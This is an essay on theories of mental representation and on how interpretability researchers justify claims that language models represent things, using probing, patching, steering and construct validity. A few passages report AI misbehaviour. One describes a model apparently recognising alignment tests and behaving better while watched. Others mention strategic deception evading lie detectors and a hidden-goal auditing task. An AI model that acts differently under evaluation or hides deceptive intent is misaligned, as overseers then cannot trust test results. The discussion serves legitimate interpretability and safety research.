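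The problem also arises when no one is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. A theory of content has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question that caused it. Interventions on a network raise the same issue. An experimenter can put a model into its plural state by adding a vector, but nobody concludes that the state means "someone has added a vector".

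Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, is purely causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates it to 1987, with a refinement in 1990. On this account, a state means "dog" if horses trigger it only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if horses never did. This may not help with a language model. If an attention head copies a plural mark from whichever noun it attends to, a change that stopped "keys" from triggering the state would probably also stop "cabinets", and vice versa.

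### Functions from selection and learning

A heart pumps blood and thumps, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that cannot pump is defective even if it thumps. Teleosemantics applies this reasoning to representation, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents of teleosemantics usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for.

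Fred Dretske argued that a state can get its function through learning. Suppose a state inside an animal reliably indicates food, and learning connects that state to a movement because the state indicates food. Indicating food is now the state's function, so the state misrepresents if it later occurs without food. Ruth Millikan placed more emphasis on the mechanisms that use the state. Snapping helped a frog's ancestors survive only when the small dark thing in front of them was food. On her view, the state that triggers the snapping reflex therefore represents food, even though a pellet can also cause that state.

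According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025), Nicholas Shea accepts natural selection, contribution to an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback as sources of function. Each stabilises some behaviours and not others. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. Shea calls producing such outcomes a task function. In a reply to critics, Shea hypothesises that task functions pick out the successes that correct representation explains, at least in many central cases in cognitive science.

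In the running example, suppose that training strengthened the connection from the plural state to "are" because the state occurred with plural subjects, which writers usually follow with plural verbs. When an attractor triggered the state, the prediction usually got worse, so those occasions did not help stabilise the connection. On this view, the state therefore represents that the subject is plural, and its occurrence on "The key to the cabinets" is an error. The same history rules out the content "the subject is more than one thing", because writers follow "The scissors" with "are" even though a pair of scissors is one object.

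However, the history doesn't determine whether the content is "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb comes next", since the same training examples favoured both. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes the main objection to such theories as being that functions are indeterminate and so leave content indeterminate. Even the frog's state could represent flies or nutritious objects. History rules out many candidates, including the contrived one above, but it may leave more than one.

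### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This "Swampman" would answer questions as thoughtfully as Davidson. The objection, as *What really lives in the swamp* sets it out, is that Swampman therefore has representations despite having no selection history, so teleosemantics is false.

Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire it once he has interacted with his surroundings and some of his behaviours have stabilised through learning from feedback. Other defenders give the case little weight. They argue that scientific categories can depend on history in ways that intuition misses. For example, Swampman isn't a member of *Homo sapiens*, because he has no human ancestors. In the abstract of a talk, Cao raises the more practical worry that cognitive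 scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists posit representations freely, whereas historical accounts make representation depend on how a system came to be.

If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of Pythia-70m, every probe, ablation and interchange intervention would give the same result on the copy as on the original. On Shea's account, the copy's states would at first represent nothing. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs evidence about training as well as about the finished network.

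The small network for matching pairs is a less fanciful case, because Geiger, Harding and Icard chose its weights by hand and it never learned anything. A defender of the view could say that the network gets its function from its design, as a thermometer does. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, compares the thermometer with a "weather rock" that hangs from a tree in Australia, with a sign explaining that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. Both objects carry information, but only the thermometer exists in order to indicate something. Müller asks whether this purpose makes the thermometer a representation in its own right or only for the people who made it.

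### What could supply functions in a trained network

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing the loss. The comparison with evolution is imperfect, because mutations are random, whereas training moves weights toward lower loss. This difference matters little on Shea's account, since learning from feedback isn't random either, and it matters less than which feedback supplies the function.

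Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that most people haven't heard, and that nobody retrains the model. Asked for the capital, the model still answers "Warsaw". Pretraining stabilised a disposition to produce probable continuations, and "Warsaw" is still the most probable one. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second network, trained on their preferences, supplies the reward. If the raters favoured true answers because they were true, then truth helped to stabilise the model's behaviour, and "Warsaw" is now a failure. A user's instructions could set yet another standard:

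| Source of the function | What counts as success | "Warsaw" after the move | "The key to the cabinets are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting what people write | Success | Usually an error, but a success where the writer made the same slip |
| Training on human ratings | Giving true, well-formed answers | Error | Error |
| A request to imitate a careless writer | Following the request | Depends on the writer | Success |

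Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it may acquire through that task. Their clearest case of a function involving the world is training on human ratings for truthfulness. More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt containing worked examples can create such a function while the model processes it. They also think a model trained only on records of a board game may acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful about pretraining in general, where the task is usually just to predict a missing word.

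CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that, although it processes pictures, its states are not about the world in the required sense, because its training gives them no suitable function. The case is stronger for a text-only model trained on human ratings. On this view, further training could also change what a state represents while leaving its causes and effects almost untouched, if the new feedback stabilises the same circuit for a different reason.

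Knowing the task of a whole system doesn't settle the content of a state inside it. Williams points out that a model whose only task is to predict text might first retrieve the true capital of a country and then adjust its answer to suit a writer who is bad at geography. Or it might rely entirely on which words tend to occur together. To distinguish these possibilities, Williams proposes shifting the activations at some layer to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the word co-occurrence statistics. The two differ when a country's name occurs more often with another city than with its capital, as may happen with Australia and Sydney. If the model retrieves real capitals, there should be a layer where improving the match with the real pairs helps more than improving the match with the statistics.

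Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values for the city in the prompt. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that both models had only been pretrained, so success should be measured by how probable the answer was in text, not by whether it was true. Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival explanation that the models were using word statistics.

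Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any system comes to have representations, and objects that teleosemantics assumes part of the answer. Selection gives a state content only if other parts of the system already use the state to guide behaviour, and Wu regards such use as already representational. The same objection applies to Dretske's learning period, because the animal must already have mechanisms that can respond to the state. Wu therefore requires a theory of how representation begins to describe the system beforehand without assuming that it represents anything, and to explain the change in the same non-representational terms.

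A defender could reply that the frog's snapping reflex needs only a causal description until selection has acted on it. Networks suit this reply because researchers can save the weights throughout training and watch a state develop together with the components that read it. Wu could answer that such a record shows when the wiring changed but not why the result counts as representing. Wu also suggests that language models may perform well without ever having made the transition to representing. The evidence comes partly from 2023 and 2024 tests in which models did poorly when meaning and word statistics did not match, and those models were much weaker than current ones.

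### Yetman's conditions and the dispute with Harding

Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions that make no mention of selection. An internal state $R$ of a system represents a feature $z$ if:

- **Information:** $R$ carries information about $z$.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use that information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables robust $z$-related behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
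- **Role:** $R$ plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman holds that the conditions are jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. A map of Toronto illustrates them. It carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk couldn't exploit either kind of information. Someone who navigates with it behaves in ways that depend on the streets and not on the ink, so the map represents the streets.

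Robustness matters because it separates representation from a look-up table, which can only return answers already stored in it. Yetman cites an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned the names to different codes while preserving the relations between colours, so the new pairs were unlikely to appear in the training data. The model scored 36% on this version, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random.

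Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, partly because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task. A city map explains how its owner can get from any point in the city to any other, and the claim that it represents the streets "for the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre" loses that generality.

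The map examples show that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. They don't show that an account of content can do without a standard of correctness, because calling the highway map mostly wrong assumes there is something its lines are meant to stand for. Yetman's conditions don't supply that standard. A model's choice of verb depends robustly on whether the subject is plural, and just as robustly on the contrived disjunction that includes the model's own mistakes, so both contents could meet the conditions. Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent, and the conditions are more convincing as a test of whether a state represents anything at all. Yetman has a point about generality, but researchers need evidence from several tasks before they make the broader claim.

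### Why similarity between models does not fix content

In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that as vision and language models became more capable, their activations on matching images and captions became more similar. They suggested that the models were converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If many networks with different training developed the same internal structure, their separate histories might seem not to matter.

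Landau and Keren, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such measurements compare only how two models arrange their inputs. Two models might both enter their plural states on "The key to the cabinets" and match perfectly in which sentences they treat as alike. The measurements would be the same whether both models wrongly represented the subject as plural or correctly represented a nearby noun as plural.

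There is also a statistical question about how much similarity there is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated models can look similar by chance. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' full tables of similarities between inputs. It depends on the covariance matrix $\tilde C$ between the two sets of activations. If the activations are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, then

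$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde C \rVert^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths of the two layers and $n$ is the number of inputs. The expected value isn't zero, and chance similarity on CKA grows with width. Another measure, neighbour overlap, takes the $k$ nearest inputs to each input in both models and counts how many they share. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, or about 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Depth inflates both measures, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs.

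To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that images no longer matched their captions, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded to zero and rescaled higher scores so that the maximum stayed at 1. For example, if that threshold is 0.30, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, with little evidence that they agree on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

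The negative half of that conclusion is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict a drop from the properties of individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall geometry.

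Landau and Keren take the work on calibration as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but calibration addresses a different problem. Shuffling can show that a similarity is greater than chance, but the disjunction problem remains even when the similarity is perfect, because it concerns what the shared structure is about. Landau and Keren address this more directly when they recommend identifying the particular states that carry content, tracing how later components use them, and asking how they contribute to success and failure on a task.

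## The operational view that a claim should say only what was measured

Arguments about the content of a language model's plural state could last as long as the debate about the frog. A researcher can stay out of them by claiming less. *Case Study: Probing Classifiers*, which assesses what probe results can establish, contrasts two reports of the same finding. One says that the model represents syntactic depth. The other says that a linear classifier predicts depth labels from the activations at layer 6 with 85% accuracy. On the operational view, the probe justifies only the second report, and anyone who wants to say more needs further evidence. (Francisco Varela used "operational" differently, for explanations that mention only processes in the system itself.)

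### Bridgman's operations

The view goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise a new way of measuring pressure before he could say what he had reached. Einstein's special theory of relativity gave him another reason to distrust familiar words. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, although nobody had specified how to check. Einstein's procedure was to check whether light from the two events arrives together at the midpoint between them.

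Bridgman concluded in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, the distance to the moon by the time light takes to get there and back, and the distance to a star by a much longer chain of reasoning. Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, these procedures define different concepts. He accepted using one word for all of them if the results agree wherever two procedures both apply, but only for practical reasons.

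Interpretability researchers took words like "encodes" and "circuit" from neuroscience and engineering and now apply them to the results of different procedures. If one paper uses "represents" for a successful probe and another uses it for a successful intervention, their claims can look contradictory even when their data are consistent. A claim that names its procedure is also easier for an outsider to check. This matters in practice because, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, so people who might use its findings in medicine or autonomous systems can't certify that they are valid.

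### Three rungs of evidence about refusal

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) develops this view in detail for language models. It uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose three rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

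The main example is refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get the model to comply anyway. Let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let $h$ be some part of its activations.

| Rung | Question | What the evidence justifies saying | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable here | Whether the model represents or computes refusal here |
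| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model, what change would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

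The associational question is whether knowing the activations $h$ changes the probability of refusal, or whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. The interventional question is how likely refusal is when the experimenter sets $h$ to the value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual, which is written $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$.

A direction can predict refusal even if the model doesn't use it to decide whether to refuse. For example, two models might each have a direction that is high on nearly every prompt they refuse. In the first model, later layers use this direction to decide whether to refuse. In the second, they use another direction that tracks violent vocabulary and happens to rise on the same prompts. A probe on the original direction would do equally well in both models, but setting that direction to a low value would stop the refusals only in the first model.

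A counterfactual question starts from a run that has already happened. The model received a prompt $x_0$ and complied, and the researcher looks for a value $\tilde h$ that would have made it refuse, so that $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1$. An average effect doesn't answer this question, because steering that raises the refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks from 20% to 60% may still have no effect on $x_0$, or may even turn refusals on other prompts into compliance.

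Joshi and colleagues argue that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are claims about interventions, because ordinary activation patching performs only the second of the three steps in Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have written if layer 5 had been in the state it enters for "The Colosseum is in". Under Pearl's method, the researcher infers the background conditions behind the original run, changes layer 5, and works out the result with those conditions held fixed.

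This argument is more convincing for concepts than for raw activations. A network's weights specify how each activation depends on earlier ones, and a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed, so patching layer 5 does show what this network would have written. For high-level variables such as location or refusal, researchers usually lack an equally complete model to determine what should stay fixed when one variable changes. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as a topic for research.

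### What the evidence pins down

Even evidence from the right rung may fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. For a probe, the estimand is how well the activations predict a property. For a steering experiment, it is how much the output changes when the experimenter adds the vector. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions together determine its value. In the example with two directions, observation alone is enough to identify probe accuracy but not the effect of an intervention.

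Evidence often leaves an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the experiments so far cannot tell apart. If patching a set of components $S$ makes a model refuse, then $S$ is sufficient to change the behaviour. Calling $S$ "the refusal mechanism" also implies that no other set would work, which the experiment didn't test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether a fixed behaviour has only one explanation that meets the field's own criteria. Data can create ambiguity too. If every cheerful text in a collection is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes, no analysis of those texts alone can separate a feature for sentiment from one for topic. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem, because many dictionaries can fit the same activations.

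Joshi and colleagues describe what researchers can learn under these limits using the idea of affordances, borrowed from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions that an environment makes possible for an animal. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. What an interpreter can find out about a model likewise depends on the interactions available. If two candidate representations behave identically under every available interaction, Joshi and colleagues treat them as equivalent for the researcher's purposes and don't ask which one is "really" there.

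This resembles Bridgman's position, except that for Bridgman a new procedure strictly defines a new concept. In the filings example, the magnet reveals a difference that existed before anyone tested for it.

A more basic objection is that causal methods need well-defined variables. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that someone has to define those variables before the formal work starts, and that reproducing the labelling process will matter more than reproducing the code. In a study of refusal, for example, a model might decline to give instructions for picking a lock but explain in general terms how locks work. The researcher has to decide whether this counts as $y = 1$, and that decision can change the size of every effect in the table. An operational report can accommodate the objection by including the labelling rule in its description of the procedure.

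### Two audits of published claims

To find out how often researchers' wording exceeds their evidence, Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. They gave each claim two grades from 1 to 3. The method grade was 1 for a probe, 2 for ablation, patching or steering, and 3 for tests such as proofs of uniqueness. The claim grade was 1 for the wording "correlates with" or "is decodable from", 2 for "mediates" or "causally affects", and 3 for "encodes", "represents", "computes" or "the circuit". The gap is the claim grade minus the method grade, or zero if the difference is negative.

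Of the 185 claims left after excluding one that was purely conceptual, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one rung and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. A typical one-rung gap was a patching experiment reported as having found "the circuit", and a typical two-rung gap was a probe result reported as showing what a model "encodes". Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space is unlikely to explain them.

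The overall figure of 53.5% is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main grading, while people defined the rungs and reviewed the worked examples. Checks of 43 claims against the original papers found errors in 16%, mostly about where in a paper the claim appeared. When seven models graded all the claims independently, their agreement on the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 as the grader to 65.6% with Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt.

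The grading rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". "The circuit" counted as a claim of uniqueness even where it might only mean "the circuit we found". Removing the 12 gaps that depended only on conventional phrases like this lowered the overall rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues present the study as a pilot that measures how readers could misunderstand papers, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

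Joshi and colleagues also use the word "encodes" inconsistently. Their checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, but in their audit they placed "encodes" on the highest rung. A probing paper that uses the word would have no gap by the checklist and the largest possible gap by the audit. "Represents" raises a similar problem, since many machine-learning researchers use it in Baker and colleagues' weak Level 1 sense. The audit therefore shows that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but how often researchers claim too much depends on what they meant.

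A causal conclusion depends on assumptions as well as data. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state those assumptions. One example is a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2 that identifies who receives something in a sentence. The causal claim assumes that the circuit contains all the pathways for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel ones, and that the chosen measure captures what matters about the behaviour.

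Lin and Liu first audited ten papers selected for the purpose, then extended the audit to 30. None of the 30 appeared to have a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26, depending on how strictly the coders applied the rule, presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed for the score to support it. By the strict rule, this was true of all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the better record of patching to earlier papers about its pitfalls.

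The coders in the larger audit read only abstracts and basic information about each paper's method. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so the count of zero is weak evidence. The other count is also imprecise, since agreement with the strict coding was only 0.25, where 0 is chance, when another person recoded the 30 papers.

Lin and Liu's proposed remedy doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Authors would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if it fails. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

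### Judging a claim by its usefulness

A more permissive version of the operational view is that interpretability should be judged by what people can do with it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a "North Star", an important goal on the way to safe advanced AI, and measures progress with a proxy task that researchers can test on today's models.

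The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately they reconstructed activations, but couldn't say what those improvements meant for understanding a model. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. The autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

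The leading example of success given by Google DeepMind's team comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for "evaluation awareness", derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team argues that the researchers' partial understanding of the model's internals was enough.

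Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would produce the same success without achieving the real goal. The Anthropic result is an example. Subtracting the vector might have stopped the model from recognising tests, which would make 8% a better estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use. Or it might have made the model behave worse in general, in which case the 8% is partly a side effect. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could try to tell them apart by subtracting the vector on ordinary tasks with no signs of a test, where only the second explanation predicts worse behaviour.

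The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Google DeepMind's team calls side effects a core difficulty in this kind of project. It also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. Its proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. In one, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to find it. Another tests the claim that a single direction mediates refusal by checking whether ablating that direction makes a model comply with harmful requests.

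The pragmatic approach still needs a way to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a generally favourable review, calls this the approach's central gap. Joshi and colleagues believe identifiability can fill the gap by showing researchers which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it is false. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework by predicting failures in advance.

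### Can a probe and a patch disagree?

Critics of Bridgman objected that if each procedure defines its own concept, two procedures can never give conflicting answers about the same thing. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature and lose the simple, unified theories it aims for. In Pythia-70m, a probe, an ablation, a patch and a steering vector at each of the six layers would define 24 concepts of grammatical number. Donald Gillies pointed out that nobody could ask whether a measurement is valid. A probe for number that actually responded to sentence length would still be a perfect measure of the concept it defines.

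Part of the objection can be answered by looking at actual cases, because some apparent disagreements involve different quantities. In Sharma, Dawes and Raval's bracket-closing networks, probes could decode nesting depth, but accuracy on the harder versions of the task didn't depend on the directions the probes had found. The two results seem to conflict only if someone reports both as answers to whether the network "represents depth".

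Other disagreements are real. Suppose that a probe and distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation from interventions, each produce a direction for the subject's grammatical number at the same layer of a model, and that the two directions are almost perpendicular. A researcher would want to know whether one method had gone wrong or the model stores number in more than one place, but strict operationalism gives no reason to ask.

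Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s and kept the operations, but gave up the idea that they are all a concept means. Edward Tolman had already measured hunger in rats by how long ago they last ate, without claiming that hunger was only that. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the approach its standard form. A construct, such as hunger or anxiety, is a hypothesised property that several measures are meant to track. A measure is valid to the extent that its results fit everything else the theory predicts about the construct, and successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour count for more than predictions about similar ones. Bridgman had also moderated his position by 1938, when he admitted that his statement about concepts and operations went too far when taken out of context. He accepted theoretical concepts, such as the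 stress inside a solid body, that connect to measurements only indirectly.

The two most important kinds of evidence are convergent validity, which means that different methods agree about the same construct, and discriminant validity, which means that a measure of one construct doesn't also respond to another. *Case Study* arranges these comparisons in a grid whose rows and columns both list probes for two concepts, distributed alignment search and an analysis of the weights. For a typical probing study, every cell that compares two measures is empty, because the researchers used one method on one concept.

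In Hao and Linzen's work on subject–verb agreement in BERT, a measurement (probing) and an intervention (reflection) converged on the same number subspace. Discriminant evidence would have to show that the subspace follows the subject's number and not, say, the number of the nearest noun. Sentences with attractors make that test possible because the two nouns differ in number.

Accepting this reply means giving up part of the operational view. If "subject number" is a construct that a probe and an intervention can both get wrong, then a claim about it goes beyond what anyone measured. The moderate version of the view allows such claims as hypotheses, as long as researchers report the procedures separately and say how far the results agree.

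Matching results from different methods are also weaker evidence when the methods share a limitation. A probe, a patch and a steering vector built from ordinary sentences with subject-verb agreement could all identify the same state without showing whether it represents the subject's number or the form of the upcoming verb. Applying more methods to the same sentences would not help, but testing a verb like "walked", which has the same form after "the key" and "the keys", could distinguish these possibilities.

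## The enactive view that cognition is explained without internal content

Enactivists doubt that an explanation of cognition needs hypotheses such as "the model represents number". In their view, cognition is an organism's continuing interaction with its surroundings, and a complete account of that interaction doesn't have to say what any internal state is about.

The view grew out of the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who objected to how their colleagues talked about adaptation. In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana (1970) describes the usual account, in which an organism's organisation represents its environment and evolution has stored coded information about that environment in the nervous system. Edge's *The Emergent Self* attributes a similar picture to traditional AI research, in which an organism must build an accurate model of an independent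 world and consult it before acting.

### Autonomy, closure and coupling

*Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997) begins with the bacterial cell. The cell's chemical reactions produce all its components, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and these components keep the reactions going. Maturana and Varela called such a self-producing system autopoietic. An autopoietic system also has a more general property, operational closure, which means that its processes depend on one another in a circle and that their main effect is to keep the circle going. Varela calls any system with this property autonomous.

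A closed system still interacts with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and reacts to heat and light. In a 1978 article with Joseph Goguen, quoted in Whitaker's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (2003), Varela admitted that the line between a system's own processes and outside disturbances is fuzzy. It becomes sharp only once an observer chooses a criterion for picking out the system.

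In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a minimal case on a two-dimensional grid. Particles of substrate and a few catalysts moved at random. Reactions turned substrate into monomers, which could link into chains and later decay. Sometimes a chain closed into a loop. Substrate passed through the loop easily, but monomers rarely did and catalysts never did. A loop with a catalyst inside therefore kept a supply of fresh monomers, which could repair the gap when a segment of the loop decayed. No part of the simulation contained a plan of the loop or an instruction to repair it.

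Structural coupling is the process by which a changeable system and its surroundings come to fit each other. An outside event triggers a change in the system, but the system's structure at that moment determines which change occurs. That change affects how the system responds next time, and the system's responses alter its surroundings. For example, shoes and feet fit each other better after a month of walking, although neither contains a description of the other.

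An autonomous system also makes some things matter. Varela's example is a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sucrose. Sucrose is food only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it to keep the bacterium alive. A chemical description of how sucrose affects the membrane and how the flagella beat does not include what makes sucrose food. Varela therefore distinguishes the environment, meaning the physical surroundings as an observer describes them, from the organism's world, the surroundings as they bear on its survival.

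This seems to provide a standard of success and failure without a history of selection, but self-maintenance alone can't be its source. As *Living systems* observes, nobody says a candle flame consumes wax because it is trying to preserve itself, even though the flame's heat keeps melting the wax that feeds it. Varela can reply that a flame, unlike a cell, doesn't produce its own boundary, but it is less clear why producing a boundary should turn a chemical process into one that can go right or wrong.

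### Operational and symbolic explanation

Varela's 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy* distinguishes operational from symbolic explanation, which is the distinction that matters most for claims about representation. According to the passages in Whitaker, any explanation restates a recorded phenomenon in terms that a community of observers finds appropriate. An operational explanation uses terms from the domain in which the system works and proposes components that could reproduce the phenomenon. (Bridgman used "operations" differently, for the investigator's measuring procedures.) A symbolic explanation uses terms from a wider context, and the observer supplies links that are not supposed to operate in the system itself.

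"Sucrose changes the membrane, which changes the beat of the flagella" begins an operational explanation of the bacterium's behavior, while "the bacterium has information about where the food is" is a symbolic explanation. To give the symbolic explanation, an observer has to compare the bacterium with the distribution of sugar, which no part of the bacterium does.

Varela had two main reasons for thinking that operational explanations do not need the concept of information. First, words like "coding" and "transmission" do not refer to actual processes in a cell, so a list of every reaction would be complete without them. Second, nothing in the surroundings is informational in itself. Whether a molecule informs a bacterium depends on how the bacterium maintains itself, so it is misleading to say that the bacterium picks up information that already exists in its surroundings.

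Varela treated functions the same way. To say that a component's function is circulation, we have to mention something larger in which the circulation takes place. He concluded that functions belong to the observer's description and cannot explain how a system operates. This directly challenges the function-based view of content, but its defenders can accept most of his argument. They use functions to explain why a mechanism exists and which of its effects count as mistakes, and an account of how the mechanism runs doesn't answer either question.

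Varela thought that symbolic and operational explanations complement each other. He held that symbolic descriptions save a great deal of effort and that strict adherence to operational explanation could become dogmatic. But he required symbols to meet a condition he called internal determination, which is that a symbol must abbreviate a regular chain of causes within the system's closure.

Varela's example is the genetic code. In a cell, a long sequence of chemical steps leads from a particular triplet of bases to a particular amino acid. A biologist who says that the triplet "codes for" the amino acid leaves out those steps. This shorthand is acceptable because the steps occur reliably inside the cell and the biologist can put them back whenever necessary. In his words, "the cell itself contains the 'interpretation' for the symbol". He added that the symbols evolution has preserved tend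 to be ones that combine like words in a language, and so can produce new patterns.

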